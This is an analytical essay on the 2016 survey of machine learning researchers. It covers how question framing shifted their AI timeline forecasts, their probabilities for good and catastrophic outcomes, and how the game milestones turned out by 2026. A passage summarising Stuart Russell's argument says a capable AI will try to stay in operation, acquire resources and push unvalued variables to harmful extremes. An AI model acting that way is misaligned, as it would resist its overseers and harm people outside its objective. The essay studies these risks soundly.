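| HLMI (every task) | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (40 years) |
| Full automation (every job) | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
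| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| A job among the last to go | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |

### Years or probabilities

Respondents who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at only 30% for the same period. These two figures match exactly in timespan because a typing error replaced 50 years with 40 in the HLMI question, though the same error spoiled the comparison between HLMI and the jobs.

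Medians can fairly be compared in this way. If half of a group thinks a 50% chance is at most 40 years away, that half must also think the chance within 40 years is at least 50%. The group's median probability at 40 years should therefore be about 50%, whatever the shape of people's individual curves. The two groups disagreed less about low probabilities, as one put a 10% chance at 15 years and the other put it at 20.

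*When will AI exceed human performance?* also gives the fixed years incorrectly, as 10, 25 and 50. The questionnaire used 10, 20 and 50 for jobs and milestones, and 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. Anyone refitting the curves from the paper's description would place every middle answer five years too late.

The 2016 survey alone provides only modest evidence that this effect is real. In the paper's logarithmic regression on HLMI dates, the fixed-probabilities framing had a coefficient of −0.34, which means dates about 29% closer (e^−0.34 is 0.71), but the 95% range runs from 1% to 49%, and the p-value is 0.044. The team had also seen the effect in earlier pilot studies, including tests on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so it isn't limited to AI researchers.

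Later surveys give much stronger evidence that the wording affects the dates. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that fixed probabilities shortened timelines, with a coefficient of −0.57. They describe this as 57% shorter, but the coefficient is on a logarithmic scale and converts to about 43%. They caution that they tested many variables, but this matters less here because the 2016 survey had already found an effect in the same direction. In 2023 Grace and colleagues collected 1,714 answers about HLMI, and the 50% date was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) tabulates the raw 2023 answers, which show the same pattern as in 2016 over a shorter period. The median person asked to name years gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median person asked about 20 years gave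 a 30% chance.

### Do fixed years always give later dates?

Grace wrote in 2017 that people "consistently" give later forecasts when asked for probabilities, and that this held for most of the tasks and occupations. That fairly describes the results for HLMI and the jobs. The only tie is for truck drivers, where both groups gave a 50% chance at ten years.

The pattern is less consistent for the milestones. Fifteen of them had a simple median of exactly ten years for a 50% chance, so if the wording made no difference, the other group's median chance at ten years should have been about 50%. It was below 50% for seven, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three (transcribing speech, assembling LEGO and imitating a particular singer). Without the five ties, the seven-to-three split is weak evidence of any pattern, because ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a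 third of the time.

Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's milestone forecasts, also objected to the word "consistently". In a sample of ten milestones, he found that asking about fixed years gave later forecasts for five, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two. He counted speech transcription as later, but its median chance at ten years was 65%, so it should count as earlier. The corrected count is four later, three the same and three earlier.

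The effect is much clearer among confident forecasts. Sixteen milestones had a 90% date of exactly 10, 20 or 50 years, so they can be compared directly with the fixed-years answers. The fixed-years probability was below 90% for 14 of the 16. For telephone banking, people who named years thought success 90% likely within ten years, while people who gave probabilities thought it only 40% likely. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 less than 1% of the time, but the comparisons aren't fully independent because each respondent judged four milestones.

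The fixed-years group was usually less confident that a task would be feasible by a late date, but only sometimes less confident about the middle of the range. One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities question assumes the task will eventually be feasible. Respondents have to say when it will be 90% likely, so someone who doubts it will ever happen has to give an enormous number of years. Some people did so in 2023, when the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years. With fixed years, a doubter can give a low percentage instead.

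People may also space their dates too closely when they have to name three in a row. For 13 of the 32 milestones, the median answers were 5, 10 and either 15 or 20 years, which look like convenient round numbers. Those 13 include tasks as different as running a street race and translating speech from subtitled films. For the same tasks, the fixed-years group gave median probabilities at ten years that ranged from 20% to 65%, so they distinguished, though not necessarily correctly, between tasks that the other group had treated as equally hard.

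Neither explanation has had a proper test. Zhang and colleagues left the cause of the effect as a question for future research.

### Every task before every job

The second change in wording produced contradictory forecasts. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so full automation by any given year must be at least as likely as HLMI by that year.

The median forecasts instead put full automation later than HLMI. Asked when each would have a 50% chance of happening, respondents said 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for full automation. Asked about fixed years, they gave HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years, but full automation only a 3% chance within 50. The forecasts for AI research were inconsistent in the same way. HLMI covers every task, including AI research, yet respondents put the 50% date for AI research 50 years away, ten years later than for HLMI.

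Different people answered the two sets of questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But the researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI. The difference must come from the wording of the questions or from what came before them.

Grace highlighted the gap at twenty years, where the median chance was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation, a factor of a thousand. About 50 people gave probabilities for full automation, so that median, and therefore the ratio, depends on one or two answers. If the middle respondent had typed 0.1%, the factor would have been a hundred. The tenfold difference between 30% and 3% is a better guide to the size of the effect, even though that comparison allows full automation ten more years.

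The 77-year gap between the aggregate forecasts is also less reliable than it looks, because fixed-years respondents gave no probabilities for dates more than 50 years away, and anything later is extrapolated from a fitted curve. For example, if someone gives full automation a 0% chance within 10 years, 0.01% within 20 and 3% within 50, the best-fitting gamma curve reaches 50% after about 105 years. If the same person were slightly more optimistic and gave 1% for 20 years, the curve would rise more gradually and reach 50% only after about 500 years.

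Still, the gap remained in later surveys. The 50% date for full automation was 104 years later than the one for HLMI in the 2022 survey and 69 years later in the 2023 survey.

### What could explain the gap

The order of the questions probably explains part of the difference. According to the questionnaire that AI Impacts preserved, the jobs group first gave forecasts for the four named jobs. Respondents then named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and gave a forecast for it. They were asked about full automation only after that. In 2016, respondents who got the HLMI question saw it near the start of the survey, without these preparatory questions.

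Within the jobs questions, the answers mostly fit together. The median was 100 years for the job that respondents named as one of the last, and 90 years for all jobs. The paper's own table gives 100 years for all jobs, and neither source explains the difference. Respondents who had just written that some job would take a century could hardly say that all jobs would take 40 years. That leaves the question of why they thought any job would take so long.

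Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for breaking an event into its parts before judging it. When people estimate how long a project will take, listing the steps first usually makes the estimate longer, because it brings to mind obstacles they would otherwise have missed. Full automation requires success at every job, so the hardest one determines the date. A respondent who has to name that job is thinking about the cause of the delay, while someone who reads "every task" may picture a typical task.

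Anchoring, in which a recent number influences the next estimate, fits less well. It could explain why the answers for all jobs stayed close to the answers for the last job. But the numbers people wrote just before estimating the date for the last job were mostly much smaller, with medians of 10, 30, 13.5 and 50 years, so anchoring should have made that date earlier.

Respondents may also have understood "task" and "occupation" differently. In their paper on the later surveys, Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but that people may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. A former AI Impacts employee considered several such readings in a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, including that "tasks" suggests mental work while "occupations" includes physical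 work. The former employee notes that this would mean another half-century of robotics research after machines had mastered all mental work. The job forecasts also count against this reading, because AI research needs almost no manual skill, yet respondents expected it to be automated later than HLMI and much later than truck driving.

The same author's best guess is that people imagine a task as narrow and well specified, whereas a job also includes vague responsibilities. This explanation fits the late date for AI researchers better, but one of the narrow milestones shows a similar conflict. People who named years gave AI an even chance of routinely proving publishable theorems in 50 years, again later than the date for every task together. This figure comes from only about 15 people, and the conflict almost disappears in the aggregate forecasts (43 years for theorems and 45 for HLMI),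 so it is weak evidence at most. If the conflict is real, it supports unpacking, because it suggests that people underrate the difficulty of "every task" even when the hard part is well defined.

Another difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People in the jobs group might have allowed for wars or other disasters, but this would explain the whole gap only if they gave science at most a 10% chance of continuing undisturbed. If that chance were higher, a 30% chance of HLMI within 40 years under undisturbed science would imply more than a 3% chance of full automation within 50 years overall. The LessWrong author also doubts that most respondents read the instructions closely enough for this to matter.

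Some respondents may have estimated when companies would actually replace their workers, although the questionnaire told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. That would make the forecasts later for every job, which is hard to reconcile with the 50% chance they gave of truck drivers being replaceable within ten years.

The LessWrong post also raises the possibility that the examples people saw first shaped their idea of "all tasks" or "all occupations". In the later surveys, respondents judged a few narrow tasks before they reached HLMI, and most of those tasks were easier than the named jobs. These tasks can't fully explain the gap, because the 2016 survey put HLMI before the milestones and still produced a gap of 77 years. The examples of jobs could have had an effect in all three surveys.

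Unpacking and a narrow reading of "task" are the most plausible explanations, but the survey can't separate them because the jobs group saw both different wording and a different sequence of questions. An experiment could separate them by giving some respondents the question about all jobs without the list, and others the list before the question about all tasks. The LessWrong author proposes asking the same people about both HLMI and full automation, to see whether they notice the conflict.

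If the HLMI group had only narrow, well-specified tasks in mind, its earlier dates are for something less capable than the AI that most safety researchers worry about, and the full-automation dates may be the better guide to what researchers expected. If the group hadn't thought about the hardest tasks, its dates are for the AI that safety researchers worry about, but the group estimated them less carefully.

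### Extrapolating from past progress

The survey also asked about progress toward human-level AI without asking for a date. Some respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and said how long they had worked in it. They then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a fraction of the total progress needed from that point for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied in that area.

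If someone has worked in an area for T years and it has covered a fraction f of the distance, then at the same average speed the rest will take

T/f − T years.

A researcher who has seen 20% of the distance covered in six years would expect another 24.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested the method. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, since 2012 he had been asking researchers he met socially how far their subfields had come in twenty years, and they generally answered less than 10%. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) puts the median projection from the roughly 15 answers he received at 372 years from 2020.

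The 2016 answers gave a much earlier date. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses, leaving out people who said their area had already reached human-level performance, and got a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. People who named years for HLMI directly had given the same date.

The result depends heavily on how long people had been in their field, which makes the match less impressive. The median projection was 24 years from 2020 for the 69 people with less than ten years' experience, 86 years for the 38 with ten or more, and 142 years for the eight with at least twenty. AI Impacts suggests that most progress may have been recent, so people with long careers remember many slow years, or that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

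Respondents may also have picked a similar fraction regardless of how many years it covered. Suppose one researcher with 5 years in the field and another with 25 both answer 15%. The formula gives 28 more years from 2016 for the first and 142 for the second, close to the medians of 28 and 146 for the least and most experienced groups. If people answered this way, the method mostly measures the length of their careers, and the median of 36 years reflects how short those careers had been.

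The two dates also describe slightly different events. The projection assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, whereas HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, including those in the slowest subfields. The projection also assumes that progress continues at a constant speed, although two thirds of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating. The first assumption makes the projected date too early for HLMI, and the second makes it too late if the acceleration continues.

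People who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a median date 32 years from 2020, compared with 44 years for people who named a narrower subfield such as robotics. This is odd for the same reason as the gap between tasks and jobs, since machine learning as a whole can't reach human level in all its tasks before its subfields do. It is another sign that people judge a broad category to be easier than its components.

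### Should the answers be combined?

The 2016 team lacked good evidence about which framing was more accurate, so it sensibly pooled the answers from both. The headline figure of 45 years for HLMI therefore reflects both groups, but anyone who saw only that number couldn't tell that the groups disagreed.

The team did not average across tasks and jobs. Adamczewski considers this inconsistent, since both changes in wording can be seen as ways of asking one question. He also thinks that readers will remember only one date, so publishing two lets them choose the one they prefer. He checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. His combined forecast from the 2023 answers gives both questions equal weight and reaches 50% in 2073. The published results reach 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs.

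A combined date is easier to quote, but it can't resolve the contradiction. Combining the dates treats a possible misreading of "task" as an ordinary difference of opinion, and no evidence supports weighting them equally. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might instead call expert opinion on the question "undefined or unstable". That seems close to the truth for the 2016 survey, because many respondents probably had no settled date in mind until they were asked for one.

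Whether fixed years or fixed probabilities produce more accurate forecasts is easier to settle with evidence. Zhang and colleagues still listed this as an open question in 2022, but the milestone forecasts can now test it directly. One group gave the chance that each milestone would be feasible within ten years, and the same chance can be estimated from the other group's dates. Those ten years ended in mid-2026, so both can be compared with what happened.

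## What did respondents expect to happen after machines surpassed people?

Respondents mostly expected HLMI to be good for humanity, but the median respondent also gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then asked how good or bad they thought its long-term effect on humanity would be. They answered by dividing 100% among five outcomes, and *When will AI exceed human performance?* reports the median for each.

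| Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues later scored the 2016 answers on a scale where neutral is 0 and "on balance good" is 1, and got an average of 0.52. The scale probably ran evenly from −2 to 2. If so, a 5% chance of extinction cancels out a 5% chance of rapid flourishing, though many people would not accept the first in exchange for the second.

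### What a median of 5% means

Each person's answers added up to 100%, but the medians add up to 80% because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person. Suppose three people assign probabilities to good, neutral and bad outcomes. One answers 90%, 8% and 2%, another 50%, 45% and 5%, and the third 10%, 30% and 60%. The medians are 50%, 30% and 5%, which total 85%. The average for the bad outcome is 22%, far above its median, because one person gave it 60%.

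The 5% figure therefore means that at least half of respondents gave the worst outcome 5% or more, and at least half gave it 5% or less. It doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expected a catastrophe. Grace published a chart with a column for each of 355 respondents, showing how they divided probability among the five outcomes. The columns run roughly from the most optimistic respondent to the least. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 3% of the 2016 respondents, or about 11 people, thought an extremely bad outcome at least 50% likely.

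A median is also a poor measure of how worried the more worried half were. The median probability given to the worst outcome was 2% in 2019 and 5% in both 2022 and 2023. But Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, the share of people giving that outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the average probability fell from 14% to 9%.

Slate Star Codex compared the 2016 medians with the answers Müller and Bostrom got from the most cited AI researchers, and described the two groups as similar. But Müller and Bostrom's figures are averages, so their 8% for an existential catastrophe isn't comparable with the 2016 median of 5%. The blog also mistakenly gives the median for "neutral" as 40% instead of 20%, which happens to make the medians add up to 100%.

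### How much weight the 5% can bear

When the results came out, Grace wrote that it was "worthy of special note" that scientists familiar with the project gave a 5% chance of something close to extinction. She also said that this might not be very surprising, and could easily be a "misuse of small probabilities or something".

"Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, which the questionnaire gave only as an example. Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017), a blogger's reply to the survey, suggests some people may have been thinking of much smaller misfortunes, such as AI researchers losing their jobs. To check, AI Impacts added questions in 2022 about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians were 5% and 10%, so the later respondents, at least, seem mostly to have been thinking of disasters on that scale.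 But the same people also answered the five-outcome question, and some may have given the same number twice.

The 2022 answers also show how unreliable estimates of small probabilities can be. The 5% was for a disaster caused by any advance in AI, and the 10% was for one caused by people's inability to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, though the two questions went to different groups of only about 150 people each. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

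The 2016 respondents saw no such examples. They had five boxes to fill, two of them for bad outcomes, and people tend to put at least something in every box. Someone whose real estimate was one in a thousand would have had to type 0.1. This could have inflated the 5%. But in the later surveys, people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, which is evidence against inexperience with small probabilities being the main cause. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

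A quarter of participants dropped out before this question, but they could matter less than the much larger number of people who ignored the invitation. Even if every participant who dropped out would have given a lower figure than everyone who stayed, the median would fall only to the 33rd percentile of the existing answers.

### How fast things would change

The survey also asked what would happen soon after HLMI. Some respondents estimated the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions", which could mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Some estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten.

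| Median chance after HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines vastly better than people | 10% | 50% |
| Dramatic speed-up of technology | 20% | 80% |

*When will AI exceed human performance?* describes explosive progress as "possible but improbable". That fits the two-year answers better than the thirty-year ones. The median respondent thought it 80% likely that, at some point in the thirty years after machines surpassed people, technology would be improving about ten times as fast as before.

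Respondents thought vastly better machines were much less likely over the same thirty years, which is odd because machines that were only vastly cheaper would count as vastly better. If computing costs kept falling by a factor of 20 per decade, the past rate given in the questionnaire, they would fall by a factor of 8,000 in thirty years. A machine that barely undercut a human worker when HLMI arrived would then become vastly cheaper, at least for mental work, even if progress did not speed up. Respondents may have expected hardware progress to slow, or they may have overlooked the words about cost.

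Respondents also judged an argument for an "intelligence explosion." The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Half of respondents thought the argument was probably wrong (26% chose "quite unlikely" and 24% "unlikely"), 21% gave it about even odds, and 29% thought it was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct.

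Slate Star Codex estimated from these answers that about 40% of researchers thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and couldn't reconcile this with their median estimate of only a 10% chance of vastly better machines within two years. The blog suggested that researchers might not know what "intelligence explosion" means, but that phrase is a label in the paper and wasn't in the question.

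The argument conflicts much less with the answers to the question about technology, which matches it more closely. A quarter of respondents gave a dramatic speed-up within two years a chance of 50% or more, and the argument allows up to five years. If the yearly chance stayed constant, a 20% chance within two years would become 43% within five. The argument also says only that the feedback loop "could" cause such a speed-up, which is easier to accept than a prediction that it will.

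### Stuart Russell's argument

The safety questions began with an excerpt from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Russell's concern is that machines, conscious or not, may become very good at making decisions, meaning that they choose actions whose expected results score highly on their objective. That objective may not match human values, which are very hard to specify. A sufficiently capable system will also try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

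Russell adds the mathematical point that a system will often push variables it controls to extreme values if its objective doesn't depend on them. Suppose a system runs a factory, and its objective counts only output. If dumping waste in a river saves money that can go into production, the system's best plan is to dump as much as possible, because the objective doesn't count the river. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

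The excerpt stopped before Russell's warning that a highly capable decision maker could have an irreversible impact on humanity. Respondents could therefore agree that the problem was important without thinking it threatened human survival.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is this an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%, not important 19%, moderately important 31%, very important 34%, among the most important in the field 5% |
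| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other AI problems? | Much less 22%, less 41%, equally 28%, more 7%, much more 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other AI problems? | Much easier 7%, easier 19%, equally hard 42%, harder 23%, much harder 10% |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | Much less 5%, less 6%, the same 41%, more 35%, much more 12% |

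70% of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, but only 36% thought working on it was at least as valuable as working on other problems in AI. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority is 47% in the table and 48% in the paper's text. With 167 answers, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

Grace read these results as "broad support" among machine learning researchers for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. The answers support the premises more than the conclusions, at least if one conclusion is that researchers should work on the problem now, because 63% thought such work less valuable than other work in AI. Support for safety research also doesn't necessarily reflect concern about catastrophe, because the questionnaire's examples of such research included making algorithms easier to interpret and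 studying policies to spread AI's benefits.

Slate Star Codex concluded that AI researchers do believe in safety research, but that very few of them saw an emergency. It compared them to people who agree that they should give their spare money to the poor and then keep it. It also multiplied the shares of experts who thought AI might come soon, might be superintelligent and might be hostile, for a rough estimate that 14% held all three beliefs. That is nearly three times the 5% who called Russell's problem one of the most important problems. The calculation assumes that the three beliefs are unrelated, and the blog got its figure for "soon" by misreading the 10% forecast for HLMI.

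Sceptics can point out that, in the same table, three in ten respondents saw no important problem and only 8% thought work on the problem was more valuable than other AI research. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics of the later surveys go further, arguing that speculative dangers distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

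Bayesian Investor offers several explanations for why people might see a serious risk and still give it low priority. The blogger thinks the most important, accounting for perhaps 30% to 60% of the puzzle, is that researchers expected the problem to become easier once they understood AI better. This fits the answers well, since the question about value was specifically about work "today" and most respondents thought HLMI was decades away. Confidence that the problem is easy fits less well, because only 26% rated it easier than other problems. As Grace notes, some people may also have thought the situation hopeless, so they could have considered disaster likely without supporting safety research.

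Bayesian Investor also considers researchers' self-interest. Suppose a researcher sees a 5% risk of extinction and a 0.01% chance of preventing it, but a 50% chance of losing their job by trying. The effort is worthwhile only if they value humanity at least 100,000 times as much as their job. The blogger hopes researchers do, but wouldn't be surprised if some don't.

### What respondents thought other people misunderstood

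The survey asked some respondents to what extent people's concerns about AI risk came from misunderstandings of AI research. *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (Grace, 2017) reports that most of the 118 who answered thought misunderstandings were largely to blame. Seventy-four described the misunderstandings they considered most important. AI Impacts sorted these replies into categories, placing some in more than one.

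The most common complaint, from 13 people, was that the public underestimates how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Ten said people overrate what AI can already do, and nine said people underestimate how hard it is to move from narrow tasks to open-ended ones. Eleven objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, and seven blamed fiction. But two said the public thinks strong AI is further away than it is.

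Grace thought the complaints about distance, current abilities and open-ended tasks expressed a single view. In this view, the few impressive examples of AI are a large fraction of everything it can do, and nobody knows how to build a machine that could get by in the world even as well as a rat. She deferred to the researchers on this, and tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she might have thought. She was less willing to defer on unemployment or conflict with AI, which are partly questions for social scientists.

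The question was also broad. "People's concerns" could mean Russell's argument about objectives or newspaper stories about killer robots, and a researcher who dismissed the stories might have taken the argument seriously. Grace also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the disagreement. In her experience, AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives, so they conclude that anyone who is worried must expect dangerous AI soon.

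## How did the forecasts about games turn out?

As of December 2026, machines have clearly reached two of the survey's eight game milestones. They can play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and they can beat professional testers at the standard set of Atari games. Both happened before the date by which the aggregate forecast gave them a 50% chance. A third milestone, explaining their moves in any game they play well, is disputed. No public demonstration has matched the survey's wording for the other five, although the forecast dates for two of them have not yet passed. The five include Angry Birds, the task respondents were most confident about.

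| Milestone | Even odds in the aggregate forecast | Median chance within ten years (fixed years) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 3 years (mid-2019) | 90% | Not met |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (early 2020) | 70% | Met |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 6 years (mid-2022) | 70% | Not met |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 6.6 years (early 2023) | 40% | Not met |
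| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 years (early 2025) | 50% | Met |
| Explain a machine's moves to a layman | 10.2 years (mid-2026) | 30% | Disputed |
| Match a novice at a random game after 10 minutes' play | 12.4 years (late 2028) | 25% | Not met |
| Beat the best Go players with a human amount of practice | 17.6 years (early 2034) | 10% | Not met |

"Not met" means only that there is no public demonstration. Laboratories tended to move on once they had beaten people at a game, often under rules that differed from the survey's, so some of these tasks may still have been feasible.

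### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player uses a slingshot to fire a fixed sequence of birds at structures of wood, ice and stone to destroy the pigs inside. The milestone requires a machine to play new levels better than the best human players, which is also the goal of AIBIRDS, a contest for computer programs that began in 2012. Respondents who named years gave the milestone a 50% chance within four years and 90% within six, according to AI Impacts. Those who gave probabilities put it at 90% within ten years, and gave no other milestone more than 70%.

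The programs were still well behind people in the 2017 contest. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) describes a match between the four best programs and 45 people at the host conference. Each player had ten minutes to solve four new levels. The best program solved three of them and scored 73,540 points, while the best person scored 178,290. All but one of the 45 people beat every program, even though they were conference visitors and not the world's best players.

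In July 2019, when the aggregate forecast reached even odds, the contest's organisers, Renz, Ge and colleagues (2019), asked in the journal editorial *AI meets Angry Birds* whether AI could overtake people at the game that year. It did not, and Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023), in *AI Birds*, reported that programs had not come close even to average players. Their evidence included a test of BamBirds, a University of Bamberg program that had won the contest three times. Given five minutes per level, it failed to solve 32 of 131 contest levels. They give the survey's forecast as around 2022, which matches respondents' date for a 90% chance but is later than their date for even odds.

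The gap was similar on Phy-Q, a separate test that uses 75 types of Angry Birds level. Its scale runs from 0 for random play to 100 for the average person. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports that the best programs scored no more than 14.

The task is difficult partly because a program has to predict how a pile of blocks will collapse without knowing their exact weight or friction. Some programs simulate the level and test shots in the simulation, but small errors at the start can produce a completely different collapse. Wolter and colleagues concluded that simulation was unreliable for all but fairly simple structures.

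Planning several shots ahead is also hard. Most programs choose the best shot for the current bird and ignore later birds. Stephenson and colleagues describe a level where the player should first knock out some wooden supports, so that stone blocks fall and expose a pig to the second bird. People saw this easily, but none of the programs solved the level.

Programs also had little chance to practise, because the contest version of the game runs in a web browser at normal speed. A program can't play millions of games overnight, as AlphaGo did. The 2017 contest was the first with programs that learned by trial and error, and the one program among them that used deep learning scored zero in both rounds it played. It did better on the published levels, but still scored less than the organisers' example program, which fires at a randomly chosen pig. By late 2022 no deep-learning program had reached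 a semi-final, according to the blog post *Angry AI Birds* (2022).

The milestone, however, doesn't limit practice as the contest does. A large laboratory could write a fast copy of the game, train a program on millions of levels and test it on new ones. The contest's level-design competition already used a copy. The entrants had far fewer resources than a large laboratory, and BamBirds relied heavily on student projects. Their defeats are therefore weaker evidence of infeasibility than they first appear.

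More recently, *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 general-purpose models that had no special training for the game. The models were shown screenshots of 34 levels and asked for the angle and power of each shot. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared 41% of the levels, compared with 65% for a human player and 18% for random shots. Like the programs of 2017, the models often failed to account for how one bird's impact would change the structure for the next. The models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

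No program has beaten the best players, so the milestone has not been met. A well-funded laboratory could probably have done it by 2026, and if so, respondents were right that it was feasible. But a 90% forecast should usually be easier to confirm than this one.

### Poker

The forecast for poker was almost exactly right. In July 2019, about six months before the aggregate forecast reached even odds, Brown and Sandholm published *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. The paper describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The World Series of Poker's Main Event is also no-limit Texas hold'em.

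Pluribus first learned by playing against copies of itself. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better or worse each alternative to its decisions would have done. It then became more likely to choose the actions that would have done better. The training took eight days on a single 64-core server and would have cost about $150 at cloud prices.

The result was a rough strategy for the whole game, which Pluribus refined during play by searching a few moves ahead. Searching is harder in poker than in chess because opponents hide their cards and can change their style. The search therefore allowed each player four ways to continue: following the rough strategy, folding more often, calling more often or raising more often. Pluribus also calculated how to play every hand it could be holding, so that its bets wouldn't give away its actual cards.

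In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. After a statistical correction for lucky cards, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). The standard error was 2.5, so a result this good would be unlikely if Pluribus were no better than its opponents.

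The test differed from the World Series in several ways. Pluribus started every hand with the same number of chips, while tournament players carry their wins and losses forward and face rising compulsory bets. Main Event tables usually have up to nine players. Pluribus also didn't adapt to weak opponents, from whom good tournament players make much of their money. Grace pointed out in 2020 that the World Series also includes other varieties of poker.

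These differences matter less because the survey required a machine to play "well enough to win". Thousands of people enter the Main Event, so even the best player in the world would lose it nearly every year. The milestone therefore only makes sense as a requirement to have the skill of a plausible winner. Pluribus had that skill at the hardest part of the game, and a large laboratory could probably have adapted it to tournaments within a year. Levermore also counted the milestone as met.

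### StarCraft from video

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build bases and command armies in real time, seeing only the areas near their own units. The milestone requires a machine to beat the best players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen".

The closest attempt is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, then improved by playing in a league of programs. A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where learning to beat paper means forgetting how to beat rock. To prevent this, DeepMind kept older versions in the league as opponents and included "exploiters", programs trained to find the main programs'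 weaknesses. After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public servers and ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the game's three races.

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, but the best professionals still ranked higher. At a fan convention in November 2019, it won most of its few games against Serral, one of the strongest players in the world. But the games were informal, and Serral played on a computer he wasn't used to.

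The video requirement is a clearer obstacle. AlphaStar received a list of visible units from the game's software, with each unit's type, health and position, so it never had to recognise anything on a screen. Earlier matches suggest that a program's view of the game can matter. In December 2018, early AlphaStar programs that viewed the whole visible map at once won all ten of their games against two professionals, TLO and MaNa. In January 2019, a newer version that had to move a camera, as people do, lost to MaNa.

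Levermore first scored the milestone as met, but changed it to not met after a reader pointed out that AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players. Both verdicts depended on what "best" means, but the lack of video input alone means no one has demonstrated the task.

A laboratory could probably have built a program that read the screen and played without a speed limit, but DeepMind moved on to other work and nobody seems to have tried at that scale. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions every five seconds to make its games with people fairer. The survey set no such limit, and a program allowed to act as fast as a computer can would have a huge advantage in battles. Recognising a fixed set of units on a screen is also a fairly ordinary computer vision problem.

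### All the Atari games

The Atari milestone came nearly five years earlier than forecast, if DeepMind's Agent57 counts. The task is to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. Badia, Piot and colleagues reported in *Agent57* (2020) that the program scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard test set. It learned each game from scratch, with the same method and settings for all of them.

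Earlier programs had failed at a few games for two main reasons. In some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points, so a program that learns only from its score gets no feedback until then. In others, such as Skiing, an action affects the score only much later.

Agent57 dealt with the first problem by adding a reward for reaching situations it had not seen before. It dealt with the second by learning a family of strategies that differed in how much they explored and how much weight they gave to later rewards. A separate part of the program tracked which strategies were earning the most points and used those more often, so Agent57 could explore widely early in training and concentrate on scoring later.

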